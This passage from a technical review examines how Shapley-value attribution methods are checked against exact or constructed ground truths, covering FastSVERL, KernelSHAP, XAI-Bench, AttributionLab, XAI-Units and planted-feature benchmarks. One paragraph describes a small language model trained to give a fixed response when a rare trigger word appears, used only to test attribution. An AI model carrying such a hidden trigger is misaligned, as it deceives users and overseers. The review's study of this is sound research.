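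### Accuracy in small Mastermind

The main test uses Mastermind-222, in which the agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Each guess has two letters and two clues, so there are eight features. With 53 states and 256 coalitions, the exact values are easy to compute.

Over 20 runs, the models of the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values each reached a mean squared error below 0.01. The models also had low errors in a seven-state grid world and in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states. The team describes Mastermind-333 as the practical limit, and could compute exact values for it only in the behaviour and prediction games.

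Whether 0.01 is a small error depends on the size of the exact values. Suppose an agent is certain to make one of the four possible guesses, but would make each with probability 1/4 if it knew nothing. The Shapley values of the eight features then sum to 0.75 for that guess. If these values are equal, a model that gives every feature a score of zero has a mean squared error of 0.009. FastSVERL's errors fall during training, so it learns more than to output zeros, but it would help to see its errors next to those of an all-zero explanation.

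In another experiment, the team trained the explanation models alongside the agent to see whether explanations could keep up with a changing policy. At the start, even an untrained Shapley model had a low error, because the untrained agent ignored its features and the correct scores were therefore close to zero. As the agent improved, the error spiked when the explanation models got only one or two updates per agent update, but stayed fairly low throughout when they got 10 or 50.

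The team checked each stage separately, which is the best part of the design. An overall comparison with exact Shapley values would have shown the total error but not its source. They trained the outcome characteristic once with the exact behaviour characteristic and once with the learned one, and trained the Shapley model with exact and learned versions of its characteristic function. Models trained on learned inputs were less accurate, so errors from the earlier networks carry over into the final scores.

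### Learning from old data

When an agent can't collect new experience for its explanation, FastSVERL can use states stored during training, but the agent visited many of them while following earlier policies. To correct for this, Beechey and Şimşek weight each stored state $s$ by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_t(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action the agent took there, $\pi_t$ is its policy at the time and $\pi$ is the policy to explain.

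In Mastermind-222, these weights reduced the error of the behaviour characteristic, but fresh data from the final policy worked better still. The explanation for the improvement is less clear than it looks. If the old policy could take every action that the final policy takes, the average weight of a state is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = 1$$

Every state therefore has the same average weight, however rarely the final policy visits it. The weights correct for the choice of action, but the training loss depends only on the states, so with enough data the weights should only add noise.

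This fits another of the team's results, from the small grid world, where the raw weights gave worse accuracy than no weights. Accuracy improved only when the team divided the weights by their sum within each training batch. This step probably helps by limiting rare, very large weights, which in practice reduces the influence of states where the old and final policies disagreed. The method may still be useful, but success in two small environments is weaker evidence for it than a sound derivation would be.

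Reusing the agent's training experience helped more with the outcome characteristic, where a network that did so learned faster than one that collected new experience under partial information. The team warns that this works only if the stored experience covers the relevant states.

### Training without a characteristic model

The characteristic model takes much of the training time and adds error, so Beechey and Şimşek also tried doing without it. For each coalition, they pick one random state that matches the known features and use the agent's action probability there in place of $v(S)$. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. The noise increases the training loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the Shapley model, so the best solution stays the same.

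In Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values. It saved little time in the outcome game, where most of the computation goes into learning the returns.

This variant is easier to apply in this small environment than it would be elsewhere. The environment has only 53 states, so many stored states share the same known features. If the features were continuous measurements, the only match might be the state being explained, which is the problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with using training data directly. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution, but this would require some of the training the variant avoids.

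### From Hypercube to games too large to check

The experiments on larger problems used Hypercube, a grid world with $n$ dimensions and side length $l$, which has $n$ features and $l^n$ states. The number of training updates the behaviour models needed to reach an error of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features at a fixed number of states made little difference.

This is encouraging, but two things make extra features look easier than they are. First, when the number of states is fixed, adding features means each one has fewer values. A cube with 64 states can have two features with eight values each, or six with two. Second, the features together divide at most 1 in action probability, so the average score shrinks as $n$ grows. If the target of 0.01 is an average over features, as in the other accuracy tests, it becomes easier to reach.

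The largest tests use Mastermind games with four-letter codes, three possible letters and four, five or six guesses. The table gives the final training loss of the Shapley models, averaged over ten runs.

| Guesses allowed | Features | States (at least) | Behaviour | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | $4.3 \times 10^7$ | 0.0013 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 30 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ | 0.0010 | 0.177 | 0.633 |
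| 6 | 36 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.0019 | 0.170 | 0.757 |

Training stabilized in every case after roughly 560,000 to 920,000 updates, with no clear increase for the larger games. This is good evidence that the method's computational demands remain manageable. Beechey and Şimşek note that it isn't evidence of accuracy, because the Shapley model learns to explain the characteristic model's output, which may be wrong.

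Even the size of the loss is hard to interpret. In the three-party parliament, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. They add up to 1/3 for a single party, whose value as a coalition is 0, and to 2/3 for two parties, whose value is 1. The exact Shapley values therefore have a loss of 1/9. The outcome loss of 0.757 in the largest game could come from strong interactions between features, poor training, or both.

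Some accuracy checks may still be possible. If the agent's policy is deterministic, each of the 81 possible codes leads to a single sequence of guesses. In the four-guess game, the agent then acts in at most 244 states, and the behaviour and prediction games average only over these. Exact values for one state would require evaluating about 17 million coalitions, which is manageable. A policy with random exploration would visit many more states, but researchers could still sample joining orders for a few states and report the uncertainty.

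### Unused guesses and a plausible story

The team gives an example rather than exact values. In the six-guess game, after the agent has made four guesses, the unused slots get scores of about zero, which the team takes as a sign that the approximation satisfies the nullity axiom.

Zero is probably correct here, but it is easy to get right. The sixth slot is always empty when the agent has to act, because the game ends once it is full. Learning that it is empty can't change any average, so its exact value is zero. The same is true of the fifth slot if the agent never needs a sixth guess. The result is some evidence that FastSVERL's final correction was small, because the correction adds the same amount to every feature and a large one would have pushed these scores away from zero.

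Some empty slots should get nonzero attributions. After one guess, an empty third slot shows that the game is at an early stage, which can change what we expect the agent to do. A model that had learned to ignore empty slots would pass the test in the example but fail in that state.

The paper also reports that the first guess, AACA, gets little credit, although its clue is needed to work out where the B goes. It calls this guess redundant because later guesses show that the code consists of one B and three Cs. The second, third and fourth guesses leave two possibilities, CCCB and CCBC, and only the clue for AACA rules out CCBC, by showing that the C in third place is correct. The agent's next guess is CCCB, so it acts as if it had this information.

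Low credit for the first guess could still be right, because the agent's later guesses may depend on the first clue and so reveal it to an observer. The paper gives a different explanation, and we would need exact Shapley values to know whether the score is right.

### KernelSHAP compared with itself

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested KernelSHAP on agents that control a lunar lander and five simulated robots. The agents observe 8 to 27 features and set two to eight continuous actions at once. The team varied the number of background states that supply values for absent features.

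Their reference values, which they call "approximately 'true'", are not exact, because they computed them with KernelSHAP itself, using 1,000 background states. They then measured how far the scores moved from this reference when they used 1 to 100 background states. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states, and with as few as five states it was smaller than the normal variation in the scores. Grouping similar states and using the centre of each group usually gave smaller errors than random sampling.

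This is practical advice for anyone who has already decided to use KernelSHAP. The comparison can't show whether the scores are correct, because any error that KernelSHAP makes with both small and large backgrounds cancels out. The team could have checked the scores in the two environments with eight features. With 256 coalitions and 1,000 background states, computing exact marginal values for all 1,000 test states takes 256 million model runs, or about four minutes at the million runs per second assumed earlier.

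Engelhardt and colleagues also compared each feature's average importance with the agent's return when they replaced that feature with its mean. Replacing more important features usually reduced the return more, with correlations between importance and return from −0.53 to −0.91 in five environments. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the correlation was −0.04, because replacing almost any feature made the robot fall.

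The Hopper result reflects a difference in what is measured, not an error in the SHAP values. The scores divide the agent's action among the features, as in SVERL's behaviour game, while the comparison measures return. A small change in action can make a robot fall over. Hiding one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. In the experiments, hiding several features together often ruined performance even when each had seemed unimportant.

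### Tests from 2026

Several later studies compare sampled Shapley values with exact ones before moving to problems where exact values are infeasible to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses simulated economies with four language model agents and five time steps, and treats each agent's action at each step as a player, for a total of 20 players. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores was typically above 0.99. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the two score vectors and ignores their overall size. At a similarity of 0.99, the error that remains after the best possible rescaling of the estimate is still 14% of the length of the exact vector.

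In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) study robots that act on camera images, body position and written instructions. Each player is one type of input during one phase of the task. They first tested their estimator on small simulated games, including one with delayed effects and one with strong interactions. With 128 sampled joining orders, its estimates had a mean absolute error below 0.03 and a Spearman correlation above 0.89 with the exact values.

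The team then applied the estimator to 30 robot tasks with 12 to 24 players each. In each task, the players' scores add up to the change in the probability of success, which is at most 1, so the average score is at most about 0.08 with 12 players and 0.04 with 24. If the error is still close to 0.03, it could easily change the order of the less important inputs. The scores also depended on how the team removed an input. Rank correlations between scores based on average images, grey images, blurring and noise were only 0.73 to 0.82. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, but the small games don't test the choice of replacement.

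*SkillShapley* (2026) first tests whether exact Shapley values are useful. Its players are the steps in written instructions for a language model agent, and three of the instruction sets are short enough to compute the values exactly by enumeration. Removing the steps with the highest exact values reduced performance faster than removing those chosen by simpler rules, such as testing each step alone or leaving out one at a time. The study then uses the exact values as the reference for several sampling methods. Checking the exact values before using them as a reference is sensible, but a removal test favors scores that predict the effect of removal, which is only one thing a user might want to know.

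Other researchers use small environments where some of the correct scores can be deduced by logic. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among an agent's actions. In one of its environments, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. The last action on the coin-flip branch should get zero credit. The paper's method gives it zero, but most of the methods it was compared with do not. This clearly tests one score but doesn't check the sizes of the others.

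The same team explained a 13-step route through a small grid in which the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. All 13 actions get similar credit when the baseline is an agent that acts at random, but the moves after the door get almost none when the baseline is an agent that always heads straight for the goal, because that agent would have made them anyway. The team estimated the scores from 4,096 sampled coalitions, although 13 actions have only 8,192. The environment has 400 states and known rules, so it should be possible to compute the exact values and measure the sampling error.

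Exact comparisons are still not routine. *ReShap* explains agents that play Atari games, and its evaluation measures how well simpler models imitate the agents and how people respond to them. The correct answer is known for one agent, which always took the same action in Ms. Pac-Man. No feature could affect its choice, and its scores were correctly close to zero. The other agents use 16 features, which gives a manageable 65,536 coalitions. Computing the conditional averages would be harder, since hardly any two recorded states would have the same feature values.

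## Synthetic data and hand-built models with known answers

Researchers can also get correct answers by construction. They generate data from a formula of their own, or set a network's weights by hand, and work out from the design what each feature contributes. These benchmarks all compare attributions with "ground truth", but the term covers three different things:

- Exact Shapley values give every feature a number.
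- The terms of an additive formula give a number to each feature that acts alone and to each group of features that interact.
- A mask lists the features that matter, sometimes with a sign.

The model $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$ ignores a fourth feature, $x_4$. For the input (1, 2, 3, 5), the term $x_1$ equals 1 and the term $x_2x_3$ equals 6, so the output is 7. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1, 3, 3 and 0. The mask, which marks the features the model uses, contains the first three. The table gives scores for three attributions, all of which add up to 7.

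| Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | Against Shapley values | Against terms | Against mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3, 0 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 5, 1, 0 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 3, 2, 2, 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Only the Shapley values test how a method splits the 6 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. They also depend most on the designer's choices, because a different baseline or rule for sharing credit would change them. The terms need no sharing rule, but they can't be used to check the split. A mask can show that a method credits a feature the model doesn't read, but it can't distinguish a feature that dominates the output from one that barely changes it.

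### Shapley values for Gaussian data

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which uses the first kind of ground truth. It draws features from a known distribution, such as a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair of features, and calculates labels from a formula. In one five-feature version, the label before rescaling is $\sin x_1 + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$, so $x_5$ has no effect on it.

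The team trained a small neural network on 1,000 such points. They knew the distribution, so they could calculate the conditional Shapley values of the network's outputs without guessing how the features were related. Their GT-Shapley score is the Pearson correlation between these values and a method's scores, so it measures the pattern of the scores but not their size. The table shows average results over ten trials with a feature correlation of 0.5.

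| Method | GT-Shapley | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.543 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.535 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.562 |

SHAPR is a version of KernelSHAP that estimates conditional removal, whereas SHAP uses marginal removal, so SHAP's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it made an error. MAPLE fits a local linear model, as LIME does, but selects neighbouring data points and features differently. L2X picks out the most informative features and never gives a negative score, so it could not have matched negative Shapley values. The team also trained it on 1,000 examples, although its inventors used a million.

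The correlation of −0.13 for breakDown suggests a fault in the setup, such as scores matched to the wrong features. This method fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, in a single greedy order, and records how the average output changes. For an additive function, these changes are the marginal Shapley values, whatever the order. If the network learned the additive formula reasonably well, breakDown should therefore have scored about as well as SHAP.

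Its lead on monotonicity is also weak evidence in its favour. This metric adds features in order of their scores and counts how often one step changes the expected output more than the next step does. All the methods scored between 0.517 and 0.562, random scores did better than LIME, and the gap between breakDown and SHAPR is small enough to be due to chance. The printed formula contradicts the description, because it counts the steps followed by a change of equal or greater size. If the code uses that formula, higher scores are worse.

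Another possible misprint could affect the reference values. The paper's formula for the conditional covariance of the absent features has a plus sign where the correct formula has a minus. With the plus sign, learning the value of one of two features with correlation 0.5 would increase the variance of the other from 1 to 1.25, when it should fall to 0.75. This would change the average of a curved function such as $x_3^2$. Anyone who uses the benchmark should check the code before relying on its values.

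XAI-Bench can also imitate real datasets. The team generated synthetic data with the same means and covariances as 11 measurements of real wines, and trained a decision tree to predict wine quality. The four leading methods ranked in the same order as before on GT-Shapley, with SHAPR at 0.95, SHAP at 0.83, LIME at 0.75 and MAPLE at 0.69. But on synthetic forest-fire data, MAPLE scored higher than LIME, 0.80 to 0.78.

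Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) evaluated five methods with XAI-Bench. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when the features were highly correlated, and the degree of correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. More features made the results worse, especially for LIME. They also found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. This limit must come from the computation needed for each coalition, since 11 features have only 2,048 coalitions. The 2021 team also computed GT-Shapley scores for datasets with 11 and 12 features.

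The effect of correlation is hard to interpret because high correlation also changes what some metrics measure. In 2021 tests, LIME's faithfulness score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99, while MAPLE's stayed fairly stable on two of the three datasets shown. Faithfulness compares a method's attributions with the change in output when one feature is missing and the others are known. At a correlation of 0.99, four known features predict the fifth to within about a tenth of a standard deviation, so hiding it hardly changes the output. These tiny changes may have little to do with the features' Shapley values.

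### The terms of an additive formula

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that are sums of terms, where each term depends on only some of the features. Each term's value is its contribution to the output, so the correct answer can be computed directly from the model.

Most attribution methods give one score per feature, but a term may involve several features. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups features that are linked by a shared term or a chain of shared terms. It then compares the terms' total contribution with the total of the feature scores in each group. In the example above, $x_1$ forms one group, and the scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$ must add up to 6.

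This can make the test very easy. In one of the paper's formulas, $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, the terms connect $x_1$ to $x_4$. The only total left to check for these features is the model's whole output, so a method could assign all of it to either feature and still pass. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this for trained models by requiring at least two groups.

One study tested five methods on 2,000 generated formulas. Errors increased with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME failed to produce any explanation for many of the harder models, so its average excluded them and it appeared to improve with more features.

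SHAP was the most accurate method on both these formulas and models trained on real data. For an additive model of Boston house prices, its scores had a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.001 from the correct contributions, compared with 0.111 for SHAPR, 0.652 for MAPLE and 0.709 for LIME. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, SHAP's distance was 0.049, and the other methods' distances were between 0.175 and 0.660.

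SHAP has a built-in advantage in this comparison. Under marginal removal, groups of features that share no term are separate games, so the Shapley values in each group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add this average back before comparing. With unlimited computation, SHAP would match the ground truth exactly, however complicated the interactions within a group, so its errors come only from estimation.

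SHAPR uses conditional removal, which moves credit between groups when their features are correlated. This probably explains some of its error on the housing data and why it did worse than SHAP here but better in XAI-Bench.

Part of the measured error for LIME and MAPLE comes from treating a slope as a share of the output. Both methods return the coefficients of a local linear model, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature values to get contributions. If a term is $x^2$ and $x = 3$, a perfect local linear fit has a slope of 6, so the contribution comes out as 18, although the term is 9.

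The paper's conclusion that all these methods eventually fail as models become more complex is too pessimistic about SHAP, because the values SHAP estimates are the correct answers in this test. The results better support the finding that a method can predict the model's output well without explaining it well. Across the datasets and models, the rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

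### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested attribution methods on an image classifier whose weights they had set by hand. The images show patches of several colours on a dark background, and the network has to identify the most common patch colour. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and works in three steps:

1. For each colour, three detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and each outputs 1 if its value matches. The network adds the outputs, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with zero, so only a complete match gives 1.
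2. It adds up the matching pixels for each colour.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities that add up to 1.

Every pixel of the target colour increases that colour's probability, every pixel of another patch colour decreases it, and the background has no effect. The ground truth is a mask with these signs. The mask is close to a set of Shapley values, because pixels of the same colour are interchangeable and so must get equal credit. If we explain the count for one colour instead of the probability, each matching pixel has a Shapley value of exactly 1 with the background colour as the baseline.

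The team measured what share of a method's scores fell on the mask and how fully the scores covered it, and combined the two into an F1 score. A method passed with at least 0.5:

- DeepSHAP passed when the team ignored signs but failed on the positive and negative pixels separately. This method approximates Shapley values by comparing the activity inside a network on the input and on several baselines.
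- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black.
- LIME depends on an algorithm that divides the image into segments. It passed with two of the three algorithms tested, and only one of these reached 0.6.
- GradCAM and two other methods that highlight only positive regions passed on the positive pixels, against a blurred version of the mask.

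The result for baselines is less informative than it looks, because both methods give zero attribution to any region that already has the baseline colour, whatever the network does. Much of the result therefore comes from the designers' knowledge of the background, which nobody has for a photograph.

Results from the same network are good evidence against perturbation tests such as insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods with an insertion test, which adds the highest-scored pixels first, and found a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ranking from the mask. They then gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. The correlation fell to 0.02, although the same pixels still mattered in the original images. For the deletion test, the correlation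 fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a network out of logical operations. Each image it classifies is a three-by-three arrangement of small patterns, and the class depends on which patterns appear in which positions. They found the correct attribution by tracing influence back from the output. An AND passes its full influence to each input, while an OR divides its influence among its active inputs.

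These rules assign credit as occlusion does in some cases and as the Shapley value does in others, so neither occlusion nor exact Shapley values could match this ground truth everywhere. When both inputs of an AND are active, the rules give each input full credit, as does occlusion, which removes one input at a time. The Shapley value gives each input half. When both inputs of an OR are active, the rules and the Shapley value give each input half, but occlusion gives each input zero because removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

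The last step also favours certain methods. For a pattern whose presence supports the class, the correct score of a pixel is the product of its traced influence, the detector's weight and the pixel's value, which has the same form as input times gradient. Input times gradient scored 0.90 out of 1 and integrated gradients scored 0.94, while none of the other 12 methods reached 0.70. KernelSHAP scored 0.44, but the images have 1,296 pixels, so much of its error could come from sampling too few coalitions.

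The network assigns one class because a pattern is missing from four positions, and the most useful finding is that no method fully explained this. Gradient methods tend to pass no gradient back through an inactive unit, and a method with a zero baseline can't assign importance to a pixel that is already zero. When patterns were present, GradCAM highlighted too much, marking every copy of a pattern, including copies in positions that the network ignores.

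Researchers from Groningen, Twente and TU Delft reported the same two faults in a successor presented in August 2026, which includes hand-built vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) also found in *BEAM* that methods explained nonlinear relationships incorrectly and were unequally accurate on positive and negative pixels. The results from hand-built transformers are evidence that these faults are not specific to one network. Other researchers have compiled whole programs into transformer weights.

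### Unit tests for interactions, cancellations and sudden changes

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small networks that each show a single behaviour, much as a software unit test checks one behaviour of a program. In the interaction test, a switch changes the weight of another feature. In the cancellation test, a switch removes another feature's effect. A third test includes features whose zero value is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. The table shows mean squared errors on the hand-built networks.

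| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | Meaningful zero | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value, sampled orders | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 |

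DeepLIFT, like DeepSHAP, compares activity inside the network with a baseline. The three gradient-based methods pass the interaction test but do poorly on the cancellation test, where sampled Shapley values do best. Lee and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' errors to the switch, which pushes the network's internal gradients to zero so that neither feature gets credit.

But the ground truth is also responsible. In these two tests, it is the change in output from adding each feature in a fixed order. The cancellation test adds the ordinary feature before the switch, and the interaction test adds it after. In the cancellation example, suppose the feature would raise the output by 6 by itself and the switch cancels this. In the interaction example, suppose the feature's value is 2 and the switch raises its weight from 1 to 3. The table gives the feature's score, then the switch's.

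| | XAI-Units reference | Shapley values | Gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 6, −6 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction | 6, 0 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 |

If the cancellation test used the order from the interaction test, the correct scores would be 0 and 0, and the gradient-based methods would pass. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so it differs from the reference scores in both tests even when computed exactly. In the cancellation test, its errors are half as large as those of a method that returns zeros, so its mean squared error would be about 0.044, a quarter of that method's 0.175. Most of the sampled version's error of 0.055 therefore comes from the difference between the exact Shapley values and the reference scores.

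KernelSHAP has the same target as sampling random orders, assuming the same baseline, however nonlinear the network is. The gap between 0.355 and 0.010 on the AND test must therefore be estimation error. That test has ten features, which give 1,024 coalitions, few enough for KernelSHAP to use them all. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods based on a linear model struggle with nonlinear networks, which is reasonable for LIME but does not explain KernelSHAP's large errors.

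The scoring in the test of meaningful zeros contradicts the test's purpose. Lee and colleagues say that a good method should give credit to a heart rate of zero, since it affects the prediction. But they define the correct score as the change in output when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero has a correct score of zero, and a method that gave it credit would be marked wrong. Nearly all the methods pass because they make the same comparison, so the test doesn't detect the insensitivity to absence that Brandt and colleagues found.

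To test how methods handle sudden changes, XAI-Units uses a function whose slope jumps at certain points, so a tiny change in the input can produce very different attributions. The test has no ground truth and measures only how much the scores move. On trained networks, they moved by an average of 97 for input times gradient, 55 for LIME, 18 for integrated gradients, 5 for KernelSHAP and 1 for sampled Shapley values. This is a reason to distrust a single explanation from input times gradient or LIME near such a point. The steadier scores aren't necessarily correct, since a method that always returned the same numbers would get a perfect result.

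The clearest success of these unit tests was finding a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One network outputs class probabilities and includes features that cannot affect them. DeepLIFT should give these features no credit, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step for scores calculated before the final conversion to probabilities, but Captum applied it to scores calculated afterwards. When the team followed the paper, the error fell to zero. A mask was enough to find this fault because detecting it didn't depend on knowing how the other features should share the credit.

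### When the model ignores the planted answer

Most benchmarks with synthetic data train a network instead of setting its weights by hand. The designer knows which features determine the label, but the network may use others. Zhang and colleagues showed this with images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test that assumed the network used both.

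Some published benchmarks have this weakness. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) released a dataset and models whose relative feature importance was supposed to be known in advance. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) object that when the background fully determines the label, a model can ignore a foreground object that is merely correlated with the label. They also trained a model on another team's dataset of dogs and birds, in which the correct attribution was supposed to be the background. The model was highly accurate with the foreground alone, so it could also use the foreground.

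Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by making the original features useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration can do no better than chance. With 200 test images, the probability of getting at least 95% of the labels right by chance is about $10^{-44}$, so a network with that accuracy must be using the altered region. The mask covers this region in both classes because a network can also use the absence of a watermark.

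The team trained 100 networks with five types of alteration, and 70 of them passed 95% accuracy. They measured the share of attribution inside the region for these 70, and expected it to be close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where random scores would put 40%. All the methods did worse with some alterations than with others, and they often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

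This is strong evidence that a user could miss the real reason for a prediction, but weaker evidence that the other 31% is wrong, because accuracy only shows which class the network chooses. Suppose a watermark raises the output by 4, while 100 pixels elsewhere each raise or lower it by 0.04 and cancel out. The network would always choose the right class, but correct scores would put only half of the total absolute attribution on the watermark. Networks trained on random labels may well depend slightly on other pixels in this way, since they can memorise individual birds.

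In another experiment, the team kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. At $r = 0.8$, a model that uses only the bird can reach at most 80% accuracy, while one that also uses the altered region can reach about 100%. If we treat the region and the rest of the image as two players dividing the 0.5 gain in accuracy over guessing, the region adds 0.5 when it joins first and at least 0.2 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is therefore at least 0.35, or 70% of the gain.

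SHAP attributed less to watermarks as $r$ increased, which is consistent with this calculation, but most other combinations of method and alteration showed no such trend. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many attribution methods are inconsistent with Shapley's axioms. That conclusion is too strong, because their bound is based on dividing accuracy on a whole dataset among features, while SHAP divides the output for a single image.

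They also changed the articles in beer reviews so that "a" or "the" alone determined the label. A network with over 97% accuracy gave these words 8.6% of its attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. This is a good reason not to read attention weights as attributions, because the network must have used the articles to reach that accuracy. It could have done so through its attention to other words, since it combined each word with its context before calculating the weights.

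An attribution method's score can depend heavily on how aggressively the model was trained on the planted feature. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, one more aggressively than the other, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. They then divided the attribution on the trigger by the positive attribution on other words. Removing one word at a time gave a score of 0.08 for the less aggressively trained version and 1.00 for the other. The trigger is marked as the correct answer for both versions, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the method failed on the first version or that version also depended on other words.

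Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, provide a way to measure how far a trained model's Shapley values can be from those of the formula that generated its data. Their players are three actions, such as treatments, and $v(S)$ is the expected outcome for a person with given characteristics when the actions in $S$ are taken. They wrote the formula for the outcome, including interactions between the actions, and calculated the true Shapley values from all eight coalitions. Then they trained a random forest on 2,200 simulated people and repeated the calculation with its predictions.

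The mean absolute error was 0.321, which is substantial given that the true contributions of the three actions average about 1.5, 0.5 and −0.2. None of the error comes from sampling coalitions, because the forest's values also use all eight coalitions. The forest identified the action with the largest contribution for 80% of people, but using the same ranking for everyone was right for 76%.

Georgiades and Varnava converted the contributions into shares and compared the result with testing each action alone. Using all the coalitions reduced the average error in these shares by 0.066, and by 0.091 when they strengthened the interactions, but made no measurable difference when there were no interactions.

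The study is about what the actions do in the world, so it rightly counts the forest's mistakes as errors. But a test of feature attribution is about what the forest does, so its ground truth should be the forest's own Shapley values. A method that explained the forest perfectly would still have an error of 0.321 if it were scored against the formula's values. Computing the forest's Shapley values also requires only eight coalitions per person.

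## What agreement with exact values shows

Suppose the exact Shapley values of three features are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. Method A returns ten times each value. Method B gets the sizes almost right but puts the last two features in the wrong order. Method C adds 0.2 to each value. How well each method appears to agree with the exact values depends heavily on which of the usual measures is used.

| Method | Scores | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
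|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 2.6, 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| B | 0.50, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.70, 0.46, 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.04 |

B ranks last by Spearman correlation and first by mean squared error. Which measure is more useful depends on what the scores are for. B is excellent for estimating how much of an output comes from the first feature, whereas A can't be used for this because its scores add up to 10 instead of 1. A is better for choosing the least important feature to drop, although B's mistake matters little here because the two features differ by only 0.02.

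Method C shows a weakness of Pearson correlation, which stays the same when a constant is added to all the scores. If the exact values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and a method returns 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the correlation is 1 even though the third feature has no effect and receives a score of 0.2.

Ties can make a method score badly on rankings even when its errors are tiny. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's rankings with exact ones for decision trees trained on six datasets with Boolean features. They sampled inputs uniformly so that both calculations made the same assumptions. SHAP ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases, and in none of the 2,048 cases from the two datasets with ten features. But features of a Boolean function often have exactly equal Shapley values. If the count treats any difference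 between SHAP's scores for tied features as a wrong order, a tiny error is enough to fail. The average size of the errors would show whether they matter.

Tests also differ in how they treat negative scores. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers remove the features that a method scores highest, retrain the model on the rest, and measure the loss of accuracy. Many popular methods have done no better than random on it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this result to the sign of the scores. A feature with a large negative score ranks last, so it stays in the data and the retrained model can learn from it. In one example, they removed 90% of the features, ranking them by the size of their integrated gradients scores and ignoring sign. The retrained model's accuracy was 6% below what random removal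 gave, so the scores had identified useful features.

### Estimation error and different targets

None of these measures shows why a method missed the exact values. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 until both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives

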